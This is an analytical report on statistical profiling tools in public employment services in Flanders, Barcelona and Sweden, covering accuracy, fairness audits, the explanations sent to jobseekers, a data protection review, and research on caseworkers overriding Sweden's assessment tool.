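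One Flemish experiment gives some support to early help for people with poor prospects. *Is There a Rationale to Contact the Unemployed Right from the Start?* (2016) describes how an employment office invited a random selection of new jobseekers to a compulsory information session in their first month and the others after four months. The early session had no significant effect on average, but people with low education clearly benefited. This subgroup result needs repeating before an agency relies on it, because the trial found no clear overall effect. Low education is also a rough guide to risk. In Desiere and Struyven's data, the education rule missed more than half of the people who stayed unemployed, whatever their origin.

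Newer work by Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, with Joost Bollens and Stijn Van De Velde, compares risk with response directly. The project, which Ernst lists as "Risk or Responsiveness? Targeting in Unemployment Policy", finds that counselling does little for the people most likely to stay unemployed for long. According to STICERD's October 2026 notice, combining predictions of risk and of response can make scarce support "substantially more effective".

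A hypothetical example illustrates where such a gain could come from. An agency has 300 counselling places for 900 people, with 300 people each at high, medium and low risk.

| Risk | People | Gain in chance of work from counselling |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 6 points |
| High | 250 | none |
| Medium | 150 | 8 points |
| Medium | 150 | 2 points |
| Low | 300 | 3 points |

Giving all the places to the high-risk group creates 3 extra jobs, while giving them all to the medium-risk group, as Austria's reasoning would suggest, creates 15. If the agency can predict who responds, it can choose the 50 high-risk people who gain, the 150 medium-risk people who gain most and 100 low-risk people, and create 18 extra jobs. It also learns that 250 high-risk people need something other than counselling. In practice an agency predicts response with error, so it would create fewer than 18.

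In Flanders, the figures above imply that the model flagged about 58% of jobseekers of foreign origin and 27% of those of Belgian origin. If VDAB moved counselling away from people at the highest risk, people of foreign origin would therefore be disproportionately affected. They might miss out on few jobs, since counselling did little for the highest-risk group, but they would also have less contact with the agency unless it offered them something better. The call by Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn for different support for the hardest to help matters because, without such support, an efficient allocation would leave the people with the worst prospects with the least help.

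The earlier finding was that Flemish caseworkers know more about a person's job prospects than the score captures. They may still misjudge whom counselling will help, so the finding does not settle whether they should choose who receives it.

### Barcelona: unequal results around a search tool

A process can also be unfair even when the score it uses is fair. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a different kind of tool, which finds candidates for vacancies. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs a service that links registered jobseekers with employers. Its staff turn an employer's request into filters and keywords and search a commercial platform called TalentClue. They then review the resulting profiles and send the employer a shortlist.

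The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. Its main measure divides each group's rate of advancing by the rate of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 counts as a warning sign. This threshold comes from 1978 US guidelines and has no equivalent in European or Spanish law.

Over the whole period, the results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. The differences appeared when Galdón-Clavell divided the data further.

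| Group | Finding |
|---|---|
| Women, jobs with mid-range pay | Shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men |
| Women aged 46 to 55 | Ratio of 0.77 |
| Non-binary candidates | Shortlisted at 0.295 times the rate of men |
| People aged 55 and over | No entries at all, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force |

Women also had lower salary outcomes in 15 of 20 sectors. The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of 2022 alone would have found a much smaller gap. The early gap is hard to reconcile with equal results overall, unless the two figures describe different steps of the process.

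Some of these findings are weaker than others. The figure for mid-range pay is just under the benchmark, and the figure for non-binary candidates is based on 285 entries. No older people appear in nearly half a million entries, which looks more like the result of a filter or a fault in the records than of many separate refusals. TalentClue does let staff filter by age. The records also contain nothing on candidates' skills, qualifications or work experience, and 24% do not give the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell compared groups within the same sector, pay band or level of education, but could not rule out that candidates' experience explained some of the differences.

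Barcelona Activa could not answer these questions either. The company behind TalentClue did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks people, or whether the company had tested it for fairness. Staff kept no record of the keywords they used or of why they left someone off a shortlist, and the platform did not record which profiles a search had excluded. Auditing the software alone or publishing its formula would not have revealed the choices that staff made before and after each search.

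## Sweden: the statistical assessment tool and what people are told about it

Since 2020, Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, has used a model called the "statistical assessment support tool" to help decide who enters Rusta och matcha ("prepare and match"), a service in which private companies coach unemployed people. Arbetsförmedlingen sends people a written explanation, which Barcelona Activa could not do for its shortlists because nobody had kept the necessary records. However, the agency has to explain a model that its own caseworkers have called a black box.

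### A tool for a privatised service

Reforms that began in 2019 handed most coaching to private companies and left the agency's caseworkers mainly with assessing who should get it. The government wanted these assessments to be more consistent and accurate, so it called for a statistical tool. It also told the agency to concentrate on reducing long-term unemployment.

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, reconstructs the procedure of 2022 from internal documents and interviews with staff. A person registers online, fills in a form and books a remote meeting with whichever caseworker is free, usually within two weeks. Nobody has a personal caseworker. The tool gives the caseworker one of three recommendations:

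- independent search, where the person looks for work mostly alone with the agency's online services
- job search assistance, which means a place with a private company in Rusta och matcha
- intensive support, such as vocational training, a language course or a closer assessment at a local office

The private service is therefore for people in the middle, because the agency regards those with better prospects as too near the labour market for it and those with worse prospects as too far away. Austria also planned to spend most on a middle group, but the Swedish agency reserved its more intensive programmes for people with the weakest prospects.

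Participants in Rusta och matcha receive only four to eight hours of help a month, according to *Utvecklade matchningstjänster*, a report to the government by the agency's own analysts (Eriksson, Pousette Lilljeqvist and Rödin, 2023). The service has three levels, A to C, and participants with the lowest predicted chances of finding work are placed in C. The agency pays companies more for participants with lower predicted chances, but the hours of support hardly differed between levels.

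### Twenty-six inputs and a moving cut-off

The 2022 model used 26 inputs, four of which described the person's postcode. The Swedish Public Employment Service now lists 16 kinds of data on its web page *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match*.

| | Main inputs in 2022 | The agency's current list |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Age, sex, country of birth, disability, education | The same, and membership of an unemployment insurance fund |
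| Work sought | Occupation, experience in it, preferred hours | Up to four occupations, experience and education for them, availability, whether the person is looking in other regions |
| History with the agency | Earlier programmes, earlier registrations, current programmes | Date and time of year of registration, category of applicant |
| Place | The postcode's unemployment rate, median income, level of education and share of foreign citizens | Municipality |

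Postcode data made up for limited information about individuals. The agency could use only data from a single database, and it could not verify what people reported about themselves. Rambjer notes that the model therefore relied heavily on the postcode and had trouble telling neighbours apart. A person's score depended partly on how many foreign citizens lived nearby. The current list does not mention the postcode's income or its share of foreign citizens, but it still includes sex and country of birth, which the Flemish agency left out of its model.

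The 2022 tool was a neural network, a model that passes the inputs through several layers of weighted sums and transforms the result at each layer. No single weight represents the effect of age or schooling, so reading the weights doesn't explain a score. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman 2024) reports that the agency trained the network on 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years, each describing one jobseeker at one moment. The network estimated the probabilities of 14 later situations, and the tool added those for full-time and part-time work within six months to get a score between 0 and 1.

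The agency compared the score with a cut-off that depended on how long the person had been unemployed. At the start of 2022, the cut-off was 0.2 for the first 250 days of unemployment and then rose steadily. From 8 September, it began to rise after 180 days. The agency recommended that people with scores above the cut-off search for work independently. It recommended support for the others, and before the cut-off began to rise, this could only be intensive support.

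Most people had to wait six to eight months before the tool could recommend Rusta och matcha, though the limits were looser for groups with generally weak prospects, such as newly arrived immigrants. Sweden calculated a score at registration but mostly waited before offering this service, even though the usual argument for profiling is that it allows early help.

The result also depended on the date. Someone who had been unemployed for 200 days and scored 0.21 would have got "independent search" on 7 September, but the same score was below the cut-off the next day because the agency had changed its rule.

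### An override in one direction only

Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score, so they could not tell whether a person was just above the cut-off or far above it. They would need to know this to decide when to give their own impression more weight. According to Berman, their screen also showed a ranked list of ten factors.

Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to place someone in Rusta och matcha against the tool's recommendation. Berman cites interviews in which some caseworkers were reluctant to ask because the committee rarely agreed. They only had to record a reason to keep out someone the tool had recommended, though the agency strongly advised against doing so. They could choose freely between independent search and intensive support. These rules did more to protect the budget for the private service than to help people the tool had wrongly left out.

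Caseworkers could also correct the inputs and run the tool again. This was sensible for fixing errors in a form that nobody had checked, but it gave them another way to get a different recommendation. Caseworkers in Poland had been able to do the same by choosing answers.

The caseworker asked the unemployed person 11 standard questions, partly to find out whether anything ruled out a programme, such as a job starting within 90 days. The caseworker also had to consider the person's wishes, but the agency's monitoring unit could sanction anyone who still refused a place.

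### How accurate the tool was

The agency found that the first version classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The tool thus closed about a quarter of the gap between random classification and perfect prediction. The same calculation gives about a third for the Flemish model, although the two models predicted different outcomes for different populations.

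Berman compares the neural network with two simpler models that the agency tested on the same data and with the same number of places to fill.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random classification | 57% |
| Linear regression | 66% |
| Neural network in use | 68% |
| Small decision tree with six linear regressions | 74% |

The agency gained two percentage points of accuracy by using a neural network that nobody can follow instead of a regression. A more readable model, with 74% accuracy, could have added another six. The agency's study of the readable model focused on how much time since registration contributes to accuracy, and the neural network left that variable out, so some of the six points may come from the extra variable rather than the type of model. Even so, the comparison does not support the idea that the agency had to accept an opaque model to get accuracy. Berman adds that,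 without a limit on places, recommending the service to everybody would have outperformed all of these models.

The register was also incomplete. When staff checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained notes about a job or full-time studies that the agency had never entered in it. Suppose the register shows that 40 of 100 people found work or a course, while notes in 20 other files record the same. The true figure is 60, but a model trained on the register would put it at 40. This error may do little harm to the ranking if it affects everyone equally. If caseworkers record outcomes less often for some groups, however, the model will underestimate their chances, and a test against the same register will not reveal the error. The 68% figure comes from such a test, so some predictions that the agency counted as wrong were probably right.

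Eriksson and colleagues followed participants for at least 18 months and counted those who had been in work or study for at least four months. The shares were 38% at level A, 33% at level B and 30% at level C. This is the order the tool was meant to produce, but the shares are close together, possibly in part because the service helped people at level C more.

Results also differed between people at the same level, whom the tool had judged to have similar chances. The analysts compared about 138,000 participants, controlling for level, starting time and the other characteristics in the table.

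| Group | Compared with | Difference in the chance of lasting work or study |
|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | Under 25 | −15 points |
| Registered for over four years | Registered for less than one year | −7 points |
| No upper secondary education | Upper secondary education | −5 points |
| Foreign-born women | Swedish-born men | −3 points |
| Foreign-born men | Swedish-born men | +2 points |
| Disability that reduces work capacity | No such disability | −2 points |

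The agency's analysts thought the tool might misjudge some groups and place them at a level with too little support. Other possible causes they named were that companies may be better at helping some people, that the payment model may reward companies for concentrating on those people, and that some participants may have needed a different programme. In the analysts' breakdown by group, roughly half of the difference between the youngest and the oldest participants comes from studying. The score did not try to predict studying, so the age gap is weaker evidence against the tool than it first appears.

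### The update of April 2023

The agency replaced the tool in April 2023, when it launched a second version of the service. Rambjer attributes the change to poor performance. The new model accounts for how long a person has been registered, which the old one handled only through the cut-offs.

The agency also told caseworkers more clearly to make an overall assessment rather than rely on the tool's output alone. It had previously told them to follow the recommendation in most cases. Eriksson and colleagues expected the changes to put fewer people in the wrong level, but they had no results yet for the second version. The 68% and the gaps between groups therefore describe the version that the agency has since replaced.

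### What the letters explained

Berman examined the letters that the agency sent under the first version. People it admitted to Rusta och matcha got a letter with the decision and the reasons. People it turned down got written reasons only if they asked, although they were more likely to want to object.

In the sample letter, the agency told the person that it had compared their information with statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market" and had concluded that a supervisor at one of the companies would help them most. The factors that had contributed most were the length of their unemployment, their unemployment history, their city and their working hours. Software produced this text from a template, and the agency instructed caseworkers not to change it.

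The software listed the length of unemployment as the first factor for everyone, even though the letter introduced the list with the words "in your case". It chose the other factors using LIME, a method that fits a much simpler model to the neural network's predictions for similar cases and uses it to estimate how much each factor adds or subtracts. The simple model only approximates the neural network. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, and comparable methods often identify different factors as the most important.

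The letters also left out whether a factor had raised or lowered the person's chances. Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated chance of 40%. The tool classes this person as too near the labour market. If age has lowered the estimate considerably, the letter lists it among the main factors, and the reader will conclude that being 50 counted as an advantage, when the result came from the short time since registration, despite the person's age.

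The largest omission from the letters and the website was how the agency set the cut-offs. It set them partly to keep the number of participants within its targets, and changed them from time to time, so a person could be "too near" the labour market because the agency had fewer places that month. The agency also gave the impression that it had considered whether this particular service suited the person, but the model estimated only the person's chance of finding work, not how much the service would improve it.

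### Whether a reader could object

Swedish law lets people appeal against a decision that affects their situation in more than an insignificant way, but to do so they need to know what to dispute. Berman compares the letters with a model letter in which Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, explains a cut in sickness benefit. The agency considers that the recipient's capacity to work has improved because they have worked 24 hours a week, which is more than half-time, for more than three months. The recipient can dispute the hours or the conclusion drawn from them.

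A letter that gives "your city of residence" as a factor does not tell the person which city the agency had on record, how it affected the decision, or whether living elsewhere would have changed the outcome. A person with an error in their record might never notice it. Letters like these would not have met the standard that the Court of Justice of the European Union set in 2025 for explaining automated decisions.

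Berman analysed the wording of the letters and did not ask recipients what they understood, so the study cannot show how many people the letters misled. Some readers will have filled the gaps correctly. Someone told that a month out of work made them "too near" the labour market can probably work out why. Recipients have more difficulty when common sense does not explain the decision, and caseworkers with a longer list of factors had the same difficulty. One told the agency's evaluators that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale".

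The agency could have fixed several of the faults without replacing the neural network, by mentioning the cut-offs, giving the recorded values and distinguishing the caseworker's judgement from the software's. Berman suggests putting the time since registration into the model, which the agency did in 2023, and then giving people one number. In the letter, the agency could tell them that their need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that it currently offers the service to people between 3 and 7. A web page could let them test how the result would change if they moved to Stockholm or took a degree.

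An agency that uses a neural network can only approximate the list of factors behind a person's assessment. With a regression, the agency could truthfully write in the letter, for example, that long unemployment had added five points to the person's need for support and a good local labour market had taken off three. According to the agency's own tests, a regression would have been at most two percentage points less accurate.

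### The data protection review

In the autumn of 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet published a critical investigation of the tool. According to *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), an article in the trade union magazine Kollega, Aftonbladet reported that the agency does not tell unemployed people when it has used the tool to profile them. It also reported that lawyers had resigned in protest, that the tool was inaccurate and that caseworkers did not know how it worked. Lund (2026), in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, adds the charge that the "black box" discriminates against jobseekers.

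The charge of secrecy is only partly fair. The agency explains on its website that it profiles people, which data it uses and what the three outcomes are. Rambjer reports that in 2022 it also told people about the profiling when they registered. But people do not learn from these general notices that the tool has scored them, or what it recommended. Someone the agency turns down may reasonably think the caseworker simply reached that view in the meeting.

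Sweden's data protection authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), announced its review in early November, after tips from the public and the press. It is examining five questions:

- whether the agency's use of the tool is lawful
- whether it is necessary
- how the tool works
- whether it makes automated decisions
- whether the agency has told registered people how it uses their data

Linn Sandmark, a head of unit at IMY, said that people need to understand how an authority handles their data when it uses AI in matters that greatly affect their lives, such as starting work or studying.

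The agency says publicly that the caseworker makes a comprehensive assessment from all available information, including the tool's recommendation. It names public interest and the exercise of official authority as its legal bases. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took the opposite view on official authority, classing job counselling as a service. A refusal or a sanction looks more like an exercise of authority than advice does.

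IMY scheduled a full-day meeting at the agency for 24 November, with six of its own staff. *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* (Wallenrud, 2026) reports that the agency had to demonstrate the tool running live and have technicians, lawyers and managers ready to answer questions. IMY also planned to check whether the agency collects more data than it needs, which is relevant to country of birth, sex and disability. If the model predicts nearly as well without one of these, the agency will find it hard to justify collecting it for this purpose.

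IMY planned to interview caseworkers who use the tool daily, to find out whether a person really reviews the recommendation. The interviews were to take place online in the weeks after the meeting. The Austrian court had only a test phase to consider, but IMY can ask caseworkers about years of practice. Their answers may differ by period. Under the 2022 rules, a committee controlled one kind of override and caseworkers could not edit the standard text, so the recommendation came close to being the decision. Since April 2023 the agency has told caseworkers to look beyond the recommendation, but the instruction does not prove that they do.

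With the interviews, the timetable ran into December 2026. A formal decision is to follow, and IMY will demand changes if it finds faults. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* describes an earlier case in which IMY stepped in, also following press reports, and Försäkringskassan then suspended a model that flagged people for benefit fraud investigations. The employment agency would find it easier to manage without its tool, since its caseworkers already interview everyone the tool scores.

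## Sweden: what happened when caseworkers overrode the tool

Swedish caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendation in 13.5% of cases in 2022. Rambjer estimated that, compared with following every recommendation, these overrides directed help less accurately to the people who needed it and slightly lowered employment over the first six months. Her study tested the usual argument for allowing overrides, which is that interviews reveal things the database lacks, such as how hard someone is looking for work.

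### Caseworkers assigned by booking slot

People book a time for their remote meeting, not a particular caseworker, and caseworkers at the central offices rotate through all the slots. Rambjer checked whether this assigns caseworkers effectively at random. Age, sex, schooling, country of birth and similar characteristics explained 23% of the variation in people's scores, but only 0.03% of the variation in how often their caseworker left other people to search alone. Strict and lenient caseworkers therefore saw much the same mix of people.

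Caseworkers also had few other ways to affect the results, since they did no coaching themselves and a separate unit checked whether people were looking for work.

The sample contains 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people whose unemployment began in 2022. It leaves out people under 25, some people with earlier long spells of unemployment, and everyone at the local offices, which did not allocate clients at random.

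### Which recommendations they overrode

The table covers a slightly larger sample of 131,363 decisions. "Coaching" means the private service, Rusta och matcha.

| The tool recommended | Caseworker chose search alone | Caseworker chose coaching | Caseworker chose intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Coaching | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

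Rambjer counts a decision as an override only if it moves someone between searching alone and any kind of programme. By that definition, caseworkers overrode 9% of the recommendations to search alone and 54% of the recommendations for a programme. They put nobody into coaching against the tool's advice, a step that required a committee's approval.

The tool's recommendation changes abruptly at the cut-off, but the share of people whom caseworkers left to search alone rose smoothly across it, so the recommendation apparently made no difference in borderline cases. Sweden's data protection authority is asking whether the tool in effect makes the decisions. It came close to doing so for entry to the private service, but not for the choice between intensive support and searching alone.

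The agency kept no single record of the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer inferred it, mainly from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a caseworker meant to place someone in intensive support but the person found a job before it began, that person would count as left to search alone. Some of the overrides in the table may therefore reflect delayed starts or people finding work early.

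### The outcome nobody sees

Judging the tool requires knowing whether the people it would have left to search alone would have found work. The records show this for most of them, but caseworkers put some into programmes, and nobody can observe how those people would have fared without one.

This is the selective-labels problem, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes it as observing outcomes only for people who received certain decisions. Bail is the standard example, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have offended if released.

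The people with missing outcomes are not a random selection either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a judge may act on information that the records lack. Similarly, a caseworker may choose a programme for someone who sounded discouraged in the interview. If two people have the same score but only one is in a programme, they probably differ in ways that affect their chance of getting a job.

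One shortcut for judging the tool is to look only at the people whom caseworkers left to search alone. This would make the tool look better than it is if caseworkers had already moved discouraged jobseekers into programmes. Another shortcut is to count everyone's outcomes, but these also reflect the effects of the programmes.

A third approach is to assume first the worst and then the best about the missing outcomes. Caseworkers left 87.4% of people to search alone, and 56.5% of those found work. If nobody in the remaining 12.6% would have found work unaided, the job-finding rate with everyone searching alone would be 49%. If all of them would have, it would be 62%. That 13-point range is too wide to detect a difference of one or two points. Rambjer found the ranges from this approach largely uninformative, although she also says they rule out an improvement by caseworkers. That is hard to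 reconcile with ranges that include the caseworkers' own average.

### Extending a line to 100%

Rambjer instead uses a method from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of American bail judges. Clients are assigned to caseworkers as if at random, so if a caseworker left every client to search alone, the share who found work would be close to the share of all unemployed people who would find work unaided. Caseworkers in the sample left between 71% and 97% of their clients to search alone, and the pattern in their results can be extended to estimate the result at 100%.

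The steps are as follows.

1. Take only the people whose score is above some cut-off. These are the people whom a tool with that cut-off would leave to search alone.
2. For each caseworker, calculate what share of these people they did leave alone, and how many of those found work.
3. Draw the best-fitting straight line through the caseworkers, with more weight on the more precise figures, and extend it to 100%. The value there estimates how many of the whole group would have found work unaided.
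4. Repeat with other cut-offs. Each one gives the tool's employment rate for a different share of people left alone.
5. Compare each caseworker with the tool at the same share.

In an invented example, three caseworkers have clients with scores above a certain cut-off.

| Caseworker | Share of these clients left alone | Of those, found work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 88% | 59% |
| C | 96% | 58% |

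The employment rate falls by one percentage point for every eight points of share, so the line reaches 57.5% at a share of 100%. If people above this cut-off make up 91% of all clients and a tool left all of them alone, 57.5% of them would find work. If a caseworker also left 91% of clients alone and 56% of them found work, the caseworker would be 1.5 points behind the tool.

The method uses only the outcomes of people who did not go on a programme, so it needs no assumption about whether programmes work. Its weak point is that every caseworker sent some people on a programme, so the end of the line is an informed guess about what would happen if a caseworker sent no one. Rambjer uses a straight line for her main results and curves as a check.

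### A fifth of caseworkers beat the tool

Caseworkers were worse than the tool at choosing who could search for work alone. For the same share of people left to search alone, employment in that group was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' decisions than it would have been under strict adherence to the tool. Had everyone followed the tool, 91% of people would have searched alone and 56.6% of those would have found work. Under the caseworkers' decisions, the figures were 87.4% and 56.5%. Because the caseworkers left fewer people to search alone, their group should have had a higher employment rate.

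This means that caseworkers sorted people less accurately by need, so more places went to people who would have found work anyway and more people who needed help went without it. It does not mean that overrides lowered employment by 1.3 points.

Rambjer also compared each method with a lottery. About 55.6% of people would have found work without help, so about the same share of those not chosen for help in a lottery would have found work.

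| Who chooses the people left to search alone | Employment among them, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | +0.5 points |
| The tool with its moving cut-offs | +1.8 points |
| The tool's score without the moving cut-offs | +2.8 points |

One sentence in the paper says the caseworkers did half a point worse than the lottery, but the table and the rest of the results show that they did better. The table also shows that the agency lost a full point through its own rule, a rising cut-off. This rule moved places from new registrants at high risk to people who had already been out of work for months, which fitted the government's instruction to reduce long-term unemployment. But measured by forecast need, it lowered the result nearly as much as the overrides did.

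Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool as the agency used it, and about 5% did better than the score without the moving cut-offs. These shares are less certain than the averages because a caseworker in the sample made only about 147 decisions. With that number, luck alone would typically move the employment rate among those left alone by about four points up or down. Rambjer corrects for this by pulling each caseworker's figure towards the average, more strongly where it is less precise. Angelova and colleagues found a similar result for bail judges, 90% of whom did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

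### Fewer jobs after six months

Caseworkers who ignore need might still allocate places efficiently by choosing the people a programme helps most. Rambjer therefore compared total employment, including programme participants, between caseworkers who often override the tool and those who rarely do. For each client, she used the caseworker's override rate on all their other clients, so that the client's own case could not drive the result.

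Caseworkers who overrode the tool more often had a smaller share of clients in work. The share in full-time work within six months was 1.4 percentage points lower for a caseworker with the average override rate of 13.5% than for one who never overrode the tool. After twelve months the estimated difference was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clients' cumulative earnings were about 3% lower at both six and twelve months.

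Most of the loss comes from whom the caseworkers chose for programmes rather than how many people they chose. Caseworkers put more people on programmes than the tool would have, which could explain some of the loss because people look for work less while they are on a programme. But this does not seem to be the main explanation, since the six-month result shrinks only slightly when people still on a programme at that point are excluded.

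In Rambjer's model, total employment equals the employment everyone would have without programmes plus the programmes' effect on participants. A loss therefore means that the programmes did less for the people caseworkers chose than they would have done for the people the tool would have chosen. She concludes that caseworkers steered people into programmes that set them back. This is possible, but her separate estimates for overrides in each direction are too imprecise to confirm it.

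She also argues that if programmes have little effect on average, allocating places strictly by risk will raise total employment. This does not follow from the model. If programmes had no effect on anyone, total employment would be the same whoever got the places.

### Bad guesses or other aims

Caseworkers may have misjudged need, or they may have had a different aim. They had to record why they overrode a recommendation for coaching, mostly in their own words, and Rambjer read and sorted the answers. The table lists the main reasons for leaving people to search alone and compares the employment rate for each reason with the lottery rate of 55.6%.

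| Reason for leaving the person to search alone | People | Employment, compared with the lottery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some degree, or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Already getting help from an organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Declined the place | 195 | −32.0 points |

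When caseworkers said that a person would find work, they were right more often than chance. Rambjer argues that these forecasts would have been worse than a lottery if poor prediction explained the whole shortfall, so caseworkers must also have had other aims. The other reasons for overriding the tool support her argument more directly. Agency rules barred company directors and people with help from elsewhere, so caseworkers who turned them away were applying the rules. Caseworkers who let someone decline chose to respect that person's wishes, since they could have insisted.

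The evidence about forecasts is weaker than it looks. In another part of the paper, Rambjer splits the forecasts by caseworker and counts only 69 cases with this reason. Employment was 35% among clients of the caseworkers who did worse than the tool and 56% among clients of those who did better, so neither group clearly beat the lottery. Most of the clients concerned had also been unemployed for at least half a year, so the average for everyone is a doubtful benchmark.

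The larger gap is that caseworkers did not have to explain the most common override, which put 10,953 people into intensive support when the tool would not have. A rough calculation from Rambjer's averages suggests that about 56% of them would have found work unaided, the same as for people in general. The calculation magnifies any error in those averages, but if it is about right, caseworkers were no better than a lottery at picking people who needed the support. They may have misjudged people's needs, or they may have seen a particular course that suited someone with decent prospects, though the six-month results suggest that such courses seldom helped quickly.

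Choosing the right people for programmes can raise employment only if the programmes work for somebody. The evidence on coaching is disputed. The agency randomly assigned some people near the tool's cut-offs to the coaching service Rusta och matcha. *En effektutvärdering av arbetsförmedling med fristående leverantörer* (2024), from IFAU, Sweden's institute for evaluating labour market policy, found no higher earnings among them after 6, 12 or 18 months. Their support cost 46% more than support for similar people whose need was judged lower, and 70% more than for those whose need was judged higher. Angelov and Daunfeldt (2026), in *Effektutvärdering av fristående leverantörers matchningsinsatser*, object that only about 55% of the people assigned to the service took part, while some of the comparison group joined it anyway. The effect of being assigned therefore understates the effect of taking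 part, by 57–71% on their figures, and most of their estimates are positive. They wrote for the employers' confederation, which has an interest in private provision, but their point about participation is sound. Coaching accounted for only about one in seven placements in Rambjer's data, so neither study provides much evidence about the intensive support that caseworkers mostly chose.

Rambjer mentions that caseworkers might also have aimed to favour certain kinds of people, such as parents, but sets this aside because it would breach a public agency's duties. Caseworkers could have had such preferences despite those duties.

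### The caseworkers who did better

The caseworkers who outperformed the tool had about the same experience and pay as the others. They overrode it a little less often (12.2% of cases against 13.9%) and left slightly more people to look for work on their own. Within six months, 43% of their clients were in full-time work, compared with 38% of the other caseworkers' clients.

Rambjer suggests learning from these caseworkers, but part of the five-point difference comes from how she selected them. She classed them as better because many of the clients they left to search alone found work, and those clients make up almost nine-tenths of the total. Some of these caseworkers will have been lucky rather than skilled. Among the clients they placed in programmes, 25% were employed after a year, against 33% for the other caseworkers. A fairer test would identify the best caseworkers using half of their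 cases and measure their results on the other half.

### Biased in favour of immigrants, or fair to need

The tool recommended a programme to immigrants much more often than to natives, and caseworkers narrowed the gap.

| Share given a programme | Tool | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |

Caseworkers did not so much take places from immigrants as add places for natives. They also reversed the order of men and women.

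Rambjer calls the tool biased in favour of immigrants. Her measure multiplies each group's share of places by its chance of finding work unaided, relative to the average:

bias = p₁ × m₁/M − p₂ × m₂/M

Here p is the share of a group that gets a programme, m is the share that would find work unaided, and M is that share for everyone. The bias is zero when p is inversely proportional to m, so a group half as likely to find work unaided should get places twice as often. Under the tool, the bias between natives and immigrants is about 7 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of almost 10.

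That figure implies that about 58% of natives and 48% of immigrants would have found work unaided. By Rambjer's test, immigrants should get places about 1.2 times as often as natives. The tool recommended immigrants 2.4 times as often, while caseworkers gave them places 1.2 times as often, almost exactly in line with the test.

But the test compares group averages, while the tool gives places to the people with the lowest chances of finding work. Suppose 7 of every 100 natives and 16 of every 100 immigrants have a 10% chance, while the other natives have a 62% chance and the other immigrants a 55% chance. The averages are again about 58% and 48%. A tool that picked out exactly the people with a 10% chance would make no mistakes and would treat people with the same prospects alike, but the formula would still show a bias of 6 to 7 points in favour of immigrants.

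So the 7 points do not show that the tool exaggerated the difference between the groups, as Rambjer suggests they do. It may have done so, since its use of postcodes could have lowered the scores of immigrants with good prospects because of their neighbours. To find out, researchers would need to check whether natives and immigrants with the same score would find work equally often. The agency's comparison of participants at the same level of the private service does not point to a large error in one direction, though the service may have helped some groups more than others.

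Rambjer gives a more suitable definition in the theoretical part of the paper, where an allocation is fair if the last person admitted from each group stands to benefit equally. If need were all that counted, a tool that ranked everyone correctly by need and used one cut-off would pass that test, however unequal the groups' shares were.

Describing an override as "in favour" of someone also assumes that a programme place benefits them. A programme can take time away from job search, and refusing a place can lead to sanctions. Among natives, more overriding was associated with lower employment, by about 1.6 percentage points within six months at the average override rate. Rambjer found no significant effect among immigrants. She interprets these results as a trade-off in which overriding narrowed the gap by giving natives more places but lowered their employment. However, the estimate for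 immigrants is also negative, at about 0.9 points, and is based on a third as many people, so the six-month data cannot show that overrides affected the two groups differently.

### One year, one kind of office

Rambjer studied the version of the tool that the agency replaced in 2023. The agency reports that the new version is 74.9% accurate, up from 68%, and caseworkers can now override it without a committee's approval. A more accurate tool is harder to improve on, but caseworkers might make good decisions when they can put people into coaching on their own judgement. Her data provide little evidence on this, because the tool recommended coaching to only 20 people in the sample before 8 September 2022.

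The follow-up is short. Only about half of the cases have a full year of data, and a vocational course may take most of a year to finish. The loss was smaller at twelve months than at six, so a longer study could find that it disappears or reverses.

Caseworkers also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the tool's data. The typical person in the sample had been unemployed for 13 days and was talking to a stranger on a remote call. The study excludes local offices, which served people who needed an interpreter or could not register online. Rambjer's results cannot rule out that a caseworker who sees the same person every month would do better.

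Elsewhere, access to an algorithm has helped staff. Stockholm University's *New Working Paper* describes a trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills in which a random selection of child protection staff could consult an algorithm when deciding which reports to investigate. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries linked to maltreatment when staff had the algorithm. Rambjer made a different comparison, between an algorithm's results with and without staff involvement, so the Swedish tool might still improve on unaided caseworkers even if their overrides make its results worse.

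Uppsala University summarises the finding without these limits in *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026), saying that overrides made targeting less accurate and lowered employment. Rambjer is continuing the work with the economist Peter Fredriksson, and they plan to examine whether caseworkers do better or worse than the tool for particular groups.

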